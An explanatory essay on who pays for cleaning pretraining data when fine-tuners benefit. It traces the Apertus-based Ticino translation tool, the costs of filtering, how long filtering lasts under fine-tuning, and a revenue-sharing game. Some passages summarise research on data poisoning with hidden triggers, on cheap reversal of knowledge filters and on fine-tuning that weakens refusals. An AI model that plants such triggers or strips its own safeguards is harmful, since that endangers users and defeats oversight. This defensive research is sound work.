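# Who pays for upstream data safety when downstream fine-tuners benefit

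## The supply chain from training data to fine-tuned product

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that make an AI product. Some collect text and images, some train a large general-purpose model on them, some adapt the model to a particular job, and some offer the result to users. In the early years of machine learning, a single organisation, often a single researcher, did all of this. Large models changed that, mostly because they are so expensive to build. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

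A few organisations, the base-model developers, train the large models. Many more, the fine-tuners, train a finished base model further on their own data for a narrower use. The deployer is whoever puts the product into use, often the fine-tuner itself.

A base model's training data contains material that can cause harm later, such as private details, pirated books, weapons-related knowledge, or text that somebody planted to make the model misbehave. Only the base-model developer can remove this material before training starts, and it pays for the work once. Much of the benefit goes to firms further down the chain and to people who aren't customers of any of these companies. A developer that considers only its own costs and revenue may therefore spend too little on cleaning the data. Whether developers actually underspend is harder to establish, and depends first on who pays whom.

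### A translation tool and where it came from

Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton in southern Switzerland, has an in-house translation tool for its civil servants. The tool's supply chain is a good one to follow because almost everything about its origins is public, which is rare.

The supply chain starts with websites, whose owners can block crawlers with a small file called robots.txt. Crawlers copy much of the rest into Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and nobody pays the owners. Some large publishers do get paid for their data. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions licensing deals that model developers struck with the Associated Press, the Wall Street Journal and Reddit. The people at risk at this step are those who wrote the pages and anyone whose bank details appear on them. Researchers at Hugging Face, the company behind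 the main site for sharing models and datasets, then filtered the archive into two big text collections, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and gave them away.

The base-model developer comes next. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained a model called Apertus, largely on these collections. This stage is pretraining, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model on an enormous amount of general text until it predicts the next piece of text well. Public institutions paid for the run, which *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes as covering 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and using up to 4,096 graphics processors.

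The same team decided what to leave out, and its choices illustrate most of what counts as data safety:

- **Clearing rights.** The team looked up the robots.txt files of the biggest contributing websites as they stood in January 2025 and applied them backwards, to pages that crawlers had copied since 2013. This cost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. For code, it kept only files under permissive licences.
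- **Removing private and abusive material.** It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and dropped the 5% of documents in each covered language that scored worst for toxicity.
- **Reducing bias.** The labels behind the toxicity score include hostility over race, gender, religion and disability, so the same filter does some of this work.
- **Recording provenance.** It published the code that rebuilds the training set, so outsiders can check what went in.

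Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge and check for poisoned data, meaning documents that an attacker plants so that a chosen phrase later triggers bad behaviour. About 250 such documents can be enough. The Apertus team planted some synthetic examples of its own for research and published them. This was not improper, but the canton and its supplier use a model trained on those examples without having made that choice. They also did not choose the nine languages for which the team built toxicity classifiers, which exclude Romanian and Ukrainian, two languages the Ticino tool has to handle.

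Developers do much of their data curation for reasons other than safety. They remove duplicates and junk because a model trained on better text performs better. This filtering can also serve safety. Hernández-Cano and colleagues skipped their toxicity filter for FineWeb-Edu, a subset that other researchers had selected for educational value, because they considered that selection strict enough. To the extent that quality filtering also removes harmful material, developers pay for part of data safety out of self-interest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, cites evidence that curating pretraining data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do.

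The fine-tuner is Artificialy, a company based in Ticino. It trained the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on translation examples in several rounds, each with more carefully selected data. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the model scored 90% on the company's own benchmark before fine-tuning and 94% after, while the larger Apertus model scored 92% without fine-tuning. Artificialy supplies the canton, and neither owes the Apertus developers anything because the licence allows free commercial use. Artificialy risks its reputation if the base model proves flawed.

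The canton is the deployer. It runs the tool in its own data centre and planned a first test with about 100 employees. If the tool mistranslates an official letter, the employee is embarrassed, and the resident who receives the letter may miss a deadline or lose a benefit. That resident has no contract with Artificialy or the universities.

Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computer centre, named the training data as an important reason for leaving the previous base model, Mixtral, whose French developer had not released its full data. So a buyer can care about upstream curation, at least when the buyer is a public body. Although Apertus is the best-documented model on the market, Belotti had a more favourable view of its data than the documentation supports. He believed that the data were "not proprietary or copyright-protected but released for AI training",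 but the Apertus team treated a missing robots.txt as permission, and an ordinary web page is normally under copyright whether or not its owner has blocked crawlers.

### The chain as a graph

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) provides a general way to map such arrangements. Each dataset or model is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if somebody used the first to make the second. A model's direct sources are its parents, and everything further back is an ancestor. In Ticino, the translation model has two parents, Apertus and Artificialy's translation examples, and Common Crawl is an ancestor. The paper's example is a healthcare app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation pretrains a language model, a second fine-tunes it, and two hospitals supply the patient data.

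A firm usually knows its model's direct sources but often knows little about earlier ones. Fine-tuning also blends these sources, so nobody can separate them in the finished model to find which one caused a fault. Control is spread across the chain, and an upstream firm can make a choice that a downstream firm cannot fully reverse.

Hopkins and Cen's team tested that last point with more than 10,000 small image classifiers. They trained base models to recognise birds under various fairness constraints, then fine-tuned them under others. The downstream developer could undo the upstream constraint, but the stronger that constraint was, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned model. The result does not transfer directly to language models, because the experiment used bird images and the upstream choice was a training penalty rather than data filtering. Even so,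 it makes it unsafe to assume that a fine-tuner can correct whatever it inherits without worsening that trade-off.

### How money reaches the base-model developer

Much depends on whether the developer releases the model's parameters. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, where customers pay to use it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or modify them, usually without paying.

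*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the payments for a hosted model. The fine-tuner prepares its own data, at its own expense, and uploads it. The developer runs the training and charges a fine-tuning fee, plus an inference fee each time the finished product uses the model. Harvey and Thomson Reuters built legal assistants this way on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for its o4-mini model.

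OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to a May 2026 update to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. Their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. If other hosts do the same, more fine-tuning will move to open-weight models, where the developer's income is less certain.

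Fine-tuners sometimes pay for an open-weight base model. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), described access through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership", but gave no price. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, a Cursor executive told reporters that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. A court filing described in The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* shows that Meta receives a percentage of what hosting companies make from its open-weight Llama models. A fine-tuner that runs Llama on its own machines does not pay this share.

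Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the criteria Cursor used to choose a base model: coding knowledge, how well the model predicted Cursor's own code, how well it tracked the state of a program, and running performance. Data safety is not among them. A technical report about coding might simply omit such checks, but nothing in the report suggests that cleaner data would have won Moonshot the business.

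Many of these fine-tuners depend on the same few developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations on Hugging Face by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. This figure counts public uploads rather than products, so it misses companies that keep their fine-tuned models private. Counts of "derivatives" can also overstate the amount of fine-tuning. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 descendants of one IBM model, but only five of the eighteen direct descendants are fine-tunes, and the rest are compressed copies.

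### One developer and ten fine-tuners

Suppose, using invented figures, that a base-model developer serves ten fine-tuners and could buy a better data filter for $10 million. (Apertus already has a few fine-tuners. Besides the Ticino tool, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* lists a family of medical models and a Basel newsroom among its users.) The filter would make each of the ten products worth $1.5 million more to its customers, who would pay exactly that much more for the product. The filter would also spare people outside the chain $3 million of harm.

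The filter is worth buying because it costs $10 million and brings $18 million of benefit, but the developer receives only part of that benefit. The developer's revenue share, δ, is the fraction of the final products' revenue that reaches it. If δ is 20%, the developer collects $3 million of the extra $15 million in revenue and loses $7 million on the filter. It would need a δ of two thirds to break even. The benefit that goes to others is an externality, a gain or loss that falls on someone other than the party making the decision.

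A clean dataset is a non-rival good, meaning that one company's use of it leaves no less for the others. This makes cleaning once at the source attractive, but it also makes the cost hard to split. Each fine-tuner keeps $1.2 million of its added revenue, so all ten could each pay $1 million and still come out ahead. But if the others covered the cost, a fine-tuner could free-ride by paying nothing, getting the same clean model and keeping the whole $1.2 million.

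### When low spending is underinvestment

Underinvestment means spending less than the amount that would maximise the combined benefit to everyone affected, after subtracting the cost. If x is what the developer spends on upstream data safety, the combined benefit is

D(x) + F(x) + T(x) − x,

where D is the developer's own gain (fewer lawsuits, a better reputation, perhaps a better model), F the gain to fine-tuners and their customers, and T the gain to third parties. Payments between the developer and the fine-tuners cancel out. So do sales that one fine-tuner merely takes from another. In the simplest case the developer weighs only D(x) + δF(x) against the cost. There is a shortfall if its chosen x is below the one that maximises the full sum.

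Low spending does not prove that the externality is causing underinvestment. If the filter had cost $20 million, it would not have been worth buying, because it would have prevented only $18 million of loss. At $2 million, the developer would have bought it despite the externality, because its own benefit was $3 million. The example also sets D to zero, which would not hold for a developer that fears a copyright suit.

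A loss to somebody downstream doesn't prove a shortfall either. Suppose each fine-tuner could repair its own copy of the model for $500,000, with the same result for customers and outsiders as the $10 million filter. With ten fine-tuners, the repairs would cost $5 million in total, so the developer is right to leave the work to them, even though they would rather not pay. With thirty, the repairs would cost $15 million, and the filter would be cheaper.

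Upstream faults can also harm third parties, who have fewer options than downstream firms. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where a supplier updates its speech-to-text model and the new version wrongly transcribes some medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. A second firm's model, which warns of sepsis, then works from faulty notes. Several hospitals drop the second firm, and some patients get treatment too late. An update causes the fault in this example, but bad training data could do the same. The sepsis firm could in principle bargain with its supplier, pay for better testing or switch suppliers, but the patients have none of these options and may never learn that the supplier exists.

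Revenue sharing can close the first gap and still leave the second. If the filter cost $16 million, a developer that owned all ten products and kept all their revenue would still turn it down, because the filter would earn the developer only $15 million. But the filter would also prevent $3 million of harm to outsiders, which brings its total benefit to $18 million and makes it worth buying. Showing underinvestment therefore requires knowing what another dollar of curation would have prevented, for whom, and whether anyone further down the chain could have prevented it for less.

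## What data curation costs and how much of it survives fine-tuning

Whether the base-model developer or the fine-tuners should clean the data depends partly on how much cleaning costs the developer and how much of its effect survives fine-tuning. Even a cheap filter is worth little if the first fine-tuning run removes its effect, but an expensive one may be worth paying for if the effect lasts and nobody downstream can reproduce it.

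### The bill for one filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full breakdown of a safety filter's costs. The researchers wanted to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon, and they measured success with questions on related but harmless topics.

The filter works in two stages. The first stage searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts selected. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training set. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. The developer drops documents that score above a chosen threshold.

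The team estimated that the whole pipeline took 0.83% of the arithmetic operations used to train the model. About 70% of that went into building the filter, which meant generating and labelling examples and training the classifier on them. Running the filter over the data took the other 30%. The code is public, so a second developer worried about the same topic could skip most of the work of building a filter.

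However, developers pay for rented machines by the hour, even when the machines are idle. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, a common Nvidia processor for AI work, or 2,880 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly price of $2.74 in actual deals in mid-October 2026 and a median advertised price of $3.53, so the run would cost between $7,900 and $10,200. Training one of the models took 15,632 chip-hours, or $43,000 to $55,000. The filter therefore added about 18% to machine time, although it added only 0.83% to the arithmetic. If the chips had worked as fast as they did in training, the filtering would have taken about 130 chip-hours, or less than two hours on all 80. They must have spent most of the run waiting or working slowly, which a developer that filtered data routinely would presumably fix.

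Either share shrinks as models grow. Filtering costs depend on the amount of text, while training costs depend on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, costs roughly ten times as much to train and no more to filter. Even at the speed of this inefficient run, filtering the 15 trillion tokens behind Apertus would cost $215,000 to $277,000. That would pay for filtering a single topic, and a multilingual dataset would need more than an English keyword list. But it is far less than the $10 million in the previous section's invented example, or the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs. If developers skip filters of this kind, computing costs are unlikely to be the reason.

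### Experts, lost documents and time

Human judgement costs more than computing. Assembling the 24,453 expert-selected papers and the accompanying tests reportedly cost over $200,000. O'Brien's team did not have to pay this, which would have been 20 to 25 times the cost of the filtering run and about four times the cost of training one model. Any number of developers can use the same labels, but somebody has to pay the experts first, and each new danger needs its own set.

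Filtering also discards text that somebody wanted. A stricter version of the filter, with no classifier, dropped every document containing two or more of the listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 34.5 million. The terms include "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so this version was bound to discard a lot of ordinary medical text. In tests on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The share of wrongly flagged documents was probably higher on the open web. With the classifier restored, the filter dropped only documents rated more likely unwanted than not, which made up 0.94% of the total.

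Filtering barely changed general test scores. The average over four benchmarks was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the keyword list alone and 57.4% with both stages, and differences that small may be noise. The two filters were about equally good at keeping out the unwanted biology. The classifier therefore saved useful documents from removal for a few thousand dollars, with almost no loss of safety.

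General benchmarks do not measure what a vaccine maker would lose by fine-tuning a model trained on very little virology. This loss is also an externality, but in the opposite direction, because the developer's caution harms the fine-tuner. A developer that ignores its fine-tuners could filter too much as easily as too little.

Filtering smaller pieces of text reduces the waste. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did. It also removed more medical ability. An unfiltered model could have matched the medical performance of their largest token-filtered model,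 which had 1.8 billion parameters, with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

Curation can also delay a model. Filtering takes a day and a half, compared with about five days of training on 128 chips, and a developer can do it before the training machines are free. Testing a filter properly takes longer, because it requires training a model on the filtered data and examining the result. The computing contract for all of the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* came to $476,000, roughly ten times the rental price of one run. A company that trains a single very large model cannot repeat the training for each candidate filter, so it has to rely on small trials. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, so small trials may understate how well a filter will work at full size.

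### Handing the search to machines

Choosing, testing and revising a filter takes skilled labour, part of which is becoming cheap. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the job to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Each agent had to pick 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to fine-tune a model that answers questions about images. The agent could inspect the pool, write a selection script, see the resulting model's test scores and try again.

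Over sessions of ten rounds, the best agent averaged 33.7 points across eight benchmarks, compared with 33.3 and 33.2 for two published selection methods and 31.9 for random selection. Fine-tuning on the entire pool scored 37.1, and careful selection recovered 59% of the gain from full fine-tuning with 1.5% of the examples. The agents were reliable, with fewer than ten crashed rounds in more than 500, but they mostly just adjusted proportions and length limits. When the instructions required them to adapt a published method in every round, one agent built a selection rule that beat the published baselines with a tenth of the data. The agents ran on models that their makers have since replaced, so newer agents may show more initiative.

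This was a test of data quality, and safety is harder to automate. An agent that selects for quality gets a score after every round, but no score reflects a harm that nobody thought to test for. Where experts have already defined the harm, machines can do much of the remaining work. In *Deep Ignorance*, language models wrote or labelled more than 60% of the 198,184 examples that trained the classifier.

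### Paying the people who wrote the text

All of these figures exclude the cost of the text itself. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of hiring people to write it from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with practically no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For the 64 language models they studied, released between 2016 and 2024, the writing generally cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as the training. These estimates are deliberately low. The same assumptions would put the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce before printing.

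*Deep Ignorance* trained each of its models on 550 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, at three quarters of a word per token, writing that much text would cost about $880 million. Filtering it by computer cost around $10,000.

The figures are so far apart because they measure different costs. The filtering figure covers the use of software to quickly choose which existing documents to keep. Kandpal and Raffel estimate a replacement cost, based on the hours people spent writing the text, which the developer never paid for. A developer that only wants to use existing text doesn't need to commission it again. It needs permission, which an author can sell to many developers. Licence fees and copyright settlements give another set of prices for the same text.

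The two kinds of cost also count differently in judging whether there is underinvestment. Machine rental and expert wages use up resources. Paying an author for an existing text transfers money from the developer to the author, so it cancels out in the total, apart from its effect on what people write in future. Such payments could still stop a project. For three of the ten organisations that Kandpal and Raffel examined, paying authors at these very low rates would take more than a year's revenue. Leaving out the text of owners who object, as the Apertus team did, is much cheaper, though it pays the remaining authors nothing.

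### Knowledge that a model never picked up

The strongest evidence that the effects of data curation survive fine-tuning concerns knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the stage a fine-tuner cannot repeat.

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered data, then tested them with multiple-choice questions on the unwanted biology. Three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone, so the team also reported results for the remaining 868. On these, where guessing would give 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 37%. In a version without the options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24% to 27%, about the level of chance.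 The filters therefore removed most of the unwanted knowledge, but the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with.

In one test, which resembled ordinary commercial fine-tuning, the team then trained the models for about 12,000 more steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) on Wikipedia text unrelated to the removed topic. The filtered models scored no better on the biology afterwards. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a treatment for finished models that scrambles their internal processing when an unwanted topic comes up. Its effect wore off quickly under the same harmless training.

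In a harder test, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining did.

For most of the supply chain, the test on harmless text matters more. A firm that fine-tunes a model to handle insurance claims isn't trying to teach it dangerous biology, and the firm gets the benefit of the filter without doing anything. But Wikipedia text is a mild test. A drug company that fine-tunes on virology papers would restore some of the missing knowledge, probably on purpose.

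Even without fine-tuning, a filtered model can use information supplied in its prompt. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on an open-book test in which the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Many products supply text this way, because the deployer connects the model to a search engine or a document store. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, so it complements filtering, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack.

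*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nevertheless ranks filtering among the most durable defences now available for open-weight models. It recommends combining filtering with other safeguards, partly because of the open-book problem and partly because researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities.

### The price of reversing a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict things such as the effects of mutations. The team trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

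The filter mainly affected viral proteins. Unfiltered models get better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grow. The filtered models showed 36% of that improvement on viral proteins and 99% on all others. But further training restored the lost ability. In the most expensive case, for the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time, which comes to $47 to $79 at the $4 an hour that the team assumed, or $32 to $54 at the October transaction price.

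The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien's team found that it lasted a long time compared with other safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues considered what an attacker could afford, and by that standard filtering is hardly a barrier. They estimate that one of the long runs in *Deep Ignorance* also cost only about $50 in machine time.

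The two cases differ mainly in the price of suitable data. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so Maiwald's team did not include the cost of finding it in their estimate. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck. They think it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, and they cite the $200,000 spent on the harmless test material. They also admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data relates to its effect. The price of reversal therefore ranges from less than $100, for someone who already has suitable data, to perhaps a thousand times that, though the higher figure is uncertain.

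Reversal may also cost more for bigger models. It took computing equal to roughly 0.06% of what was used to train the model in *Deep Ignorance* and, by the usual rule for estimating training operations, 0.25% to 0.4% for the largest protein model. For a model that cost $200 million to train, those shares would be $120,000 to $800,000, enough to deter an individual but hardly a government. However, both shares come from small models, and the evidence on whether the share rises with model size is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens, relative to pretraining, to recover, which contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford.

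Because filtering can be reversed cheaply, over-filtering burdens legitimate fine-tuners less than the count of lost documents suggests, at least if they have good data of their own. A vaccine maker that inherits a model with too little virology, for example, probably owns the papers it needs and could restore much of the knowledge for a modest sum. The protein models, however, lost a little accuracy on non-viral proteins when their filtering was reversed.

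Before any further training, models with circuit breaking did slightly better than filtered ones on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the version without options. A fine-tuner may therefore get much of the protection without upstream help if it applies such a treatment as its last step and keeps the model on its own servers, where nobody else can train it. If it publishes the parameters, further training can easily undo the treatment, and only the base-model developer could have protected the model better. The case for paying for upstream filtering is therefore stronger for open-weight models, which also bring their developers the least revenue.

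### Bias

Upstream work on bias has a weaker record. Several of the direct tests are years old and used models that are tiny by current standards, so they are not a good guide to today's systems.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa with an extra objective that discouraged bias, then fine-tuned it again without that objective, as a customer unconcerned about bias might. One task was to detect hate speech, where models wrongly flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". The team measured how unevenly these false alarms fell on different groups. On one set of test sentences, the measure was 21.5 for an untreated model, 10.0 with the upstream treatment and 4.8 when the final fine-tuner applied the treatment instead. On a second set, drawn from the same source as the training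 data, upstream treatment lowered the measure only from 35.6 to 34.3, while downstream treatment lowered it to 18.7.

The benefit carried over, but the fine-tuner could do better on its own. The reason for looking upstream was that small firms may lack the skills and data to do this, such as labels showing which texts are in a minority dialect. The upstream step in this study was itself a round of fine-tuning and involved no cleaning of pretraining data.

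Later work was less encouraging. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) ran experiments much like those of Steed and colleagues (2022), with mostly similar results. They added random noise to some of the parameters of BERT, another early language model, and then fine-tuned it to sort online biographies by occupation and to flag toxic comments. The fine-tuned models were about as biased as they were without the noise. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained much more of their bias than the base model's did.

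The paper's title overstates its results. The experiment used random noise, which is a poor imitation of careful curation, so it cannot show that careful curation would fail. The base model clearly mattered in the toxic-comments task, where the fine-tuned model flagged the word "gay" by itself as toxic. Baksi and colleagues attribute this to how people use the word on the web. Deleting every mention of such words from the fine-tuning data helped only when the model had not been pretrained, so the fine-tuner could not remove the inherited prejudice by cleaning its own data.

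The biographies also show that downstream work can be fiddly. Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation did not change the bias, but deleting 75 words closely associated with "he" or "she" reduced it.

The bird classifiers of Hopkins, Cen and colleagues also suggest that upstream choices have lasting effects, because undoing an upstream constraint involved a tradeoff. None of these studies filtered a large language model's pretraining data for bias and then followed the effect through fine-tuning, which would settle what an upstream developer gets for its money.

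### Toxicity, unsafe images and refusals

Developers also filter data to change how a model tends to behave, for instance to make it less abusive. The results are much less consistent than when they filter out knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Other researchers had already found that such filtered models could be easier to manipulate after safety training.

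O'Brien's team guesses that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, while being rude takes no special knowledge. The team also suggests that a model may need some exposure to abuse before it can learn to reject it. Rathi and Radford's results on medicine fit this guess, since models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. If the guess is right, a toxicity filter like the one the Apertus team used may even leave the fine-tuner with more work.

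Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections that differed only in size and share of unsafe pictures. Nine in ten of the test prompts were meant to provoke unsafe images. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, as in the original collection, 20.6% of the generated images were unsafe. When none were, the figure was 16.6%. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe whatever the training data, so a fine-tuner that tried only those prompts would not notice the difference. Removing the unsafe pictures did not measurably reduce image quality.

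The team then fine-tuned the clean model on a small set of safe, real images. The share of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points, about twice the reduction from filtering. Fine-tuning may not be the whole cause, because the original collection consisted of synthetic images, and a generator trained from the start on clean real images also did worse, at 23.1%. Either way, someone who fine-tunes on harmless images can lose the benefit of filtering without knowing it.

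After pretraining, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken this too. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on harmless instructions and answers, and found that even this can weaken refusals. The fine-tuned model they examined could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more likely to comply with any request. Ordinary toxicity filters miss the examples responsible because nothing in them is toxic. Open-ended questions, especially those with long answers, weakened refusals the most.

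Refusals come from safety training rather than data curation, but they matter here because the fine-tuner is well placed to protect them. Zhang and colleagues score each fine-tuning example by how strongly it pushes the model towards compliance, then remove the highest-scoring examples before training. The fine-tuner needs only its own data, some computing and a few reference examples. It may have to repeat the work when it changes base models, since an example that is safe for one model can weaken another's refusals. A different paper with the same name, *DataShield* (2026), uses several models to estimate the risk, so that a fine-tuner can reuse the cleaned dataset across base models.

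### Planted text and cleared rights

Behaviour that an attacker plants through training text could survive a good deal of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly corrects behaviour that its examples cover, and those examples will rarely include the attacker's trigger phrase, because the fine-tuner does not know it. How much of the planted behaviour survives will depend on the model and the later training, and cannot be inferred from the results on removed knowledge.

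Planted falsehoods may be less robust. O'Brien's team mixed made-up documents full of false biology into the last phase of pretraining, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn afterwards. This helped slightly on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests the models were more likely to improve at the unwanted biology than to get worse. The result is weak evidence about hidden triggers, because false facts have to compete with all the true text in the dataset and a rare secret phrase does not. Fine-tuners can screen their own examples for planted text, but not a base dataset they have never seen.

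Fine-tuning does not undo rights clearance or erase provenance records, because they concern what the developer copied and when. For the same reason, a fine-tuner cannot supply them afterwards. Even the developer would struggle to do so, since, as Kandpal and Raffel point out, most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them.

The table compares the durability of each benefit with what a fine-tuner could do later.

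| Benefit of upstream work | How well it survives fine-tuning | Could a fine-tuner achieve the same later, and at what cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge left out of a language model | Well under unrelated fine-tuning. Deliberate reversal costs about $50 in machine time, plus data that may cost tens of thousands of dollars. No protection when the prompt supplies the information. | Partly. Treating the finished model works if it stays on the fine-tuner's servers, but each fine-tuner has to pay for the treatment. It wears off if others train the model further. |
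| Viral proteins left out of a protein model | Poorly against deliberate reversal, which costs less than $80 because the data is mostly public. | Not tested. Controlling access to the model or the data would help. |
| Less bias | Mixed, and the direct tests are old. | Often yes, and sometimes better. It takes labels and skilled work for each product, and some inherited associations remain. |
| Less toxic text | Inconsistent. Filtering may make later safety training harder. | Probably, through safety training, at a separate cost for each product. |
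| Fewer unsafe images | Poorly. Harmless fine-tuning cost about twice what the filter had gained. | Partly, with filters on prompts and outputs, which cost something for as long as the product runs. |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Can weaken even under harmless fine-tuning. | Yes, by screening its own examples, for a modest amount of computing. It may need repeating for each base model. |
| No planted triggers | A clean dataset stays clean, but a trigger that gets through may last, because fine-tuners do not know what to look for. | Hardly. It can screen its own data but not the base dataset. |
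| Cleared rights and provenance records | Fully for the base data. The fine-tuner's own data needs separate clearance. | No. Its only remedy is to switch to another base model. |

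## Why a base-model developer may spend too little on safety

Fine-tuners cannot make up for some missing upstream work, such as clearing rights, and can make up for other work only at a cost. Whether the developer does this work depends partly on what it earns from it. The earlier example of one developer and ten fine-tuners treated the developer's decision as a single purchase and gave the fine-tuners nothing to decide. Two recent models drop both simplifications by using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In both, the developer can spend too little. The final product is less safe as a result in one model, while in the other it is usually just as safe but the industry spends more to make it so.

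### One developer and one fine-tuner

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship as a game with three steps. The developer and the fine-tuner first agree on the revenue share, δ. The developer then improves the model's performance at its own expense. Finally, the fine-tuner improves it further, also at its own expense, and the two split the revenue. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) applies the same game to safety, which it reduces to a single number.

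Call the level of safety that the developer reaches β₀ and the level of the finished product β₁. Each unit of final safety brings in r of revenue. The profits are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

fine-tuner: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ say how expensive safety work is for each of them. Because of the squares, each further unit costs more than the one before. The fine-tuner's cost depends only on what it adds, so its first improvements are cheap wherever the developer stopped.

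The way to solve such a game is to start from the last step. The fine-tuner keeps adding safety until the next bit would cost more than its share of the revenue from it, which happens after (1 − δ)r/2c₁. The developer can foresee this amount and cannot change it, since the developer's own level does not appear in it. It therefore weighs only its own costs against its own share and stops at δr/2c₀. Final safety is the sum of the two:

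β₁ = δr/2c₀ + (1 − δ)r/2c₁

If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1, the product's safety level is δ/2 + (1 − δ)/2, which equals 1/2 for any revenue share δ. Changing δ moves safety work from one firm to the other without making the product any safer. A single company that owned both firms would set safety work at 1/2 at each stage, reach a safety level of 1 and earn 1/2 in total. The two separate firms together earn at most 3/8, which they reach when they split the revenue equally.

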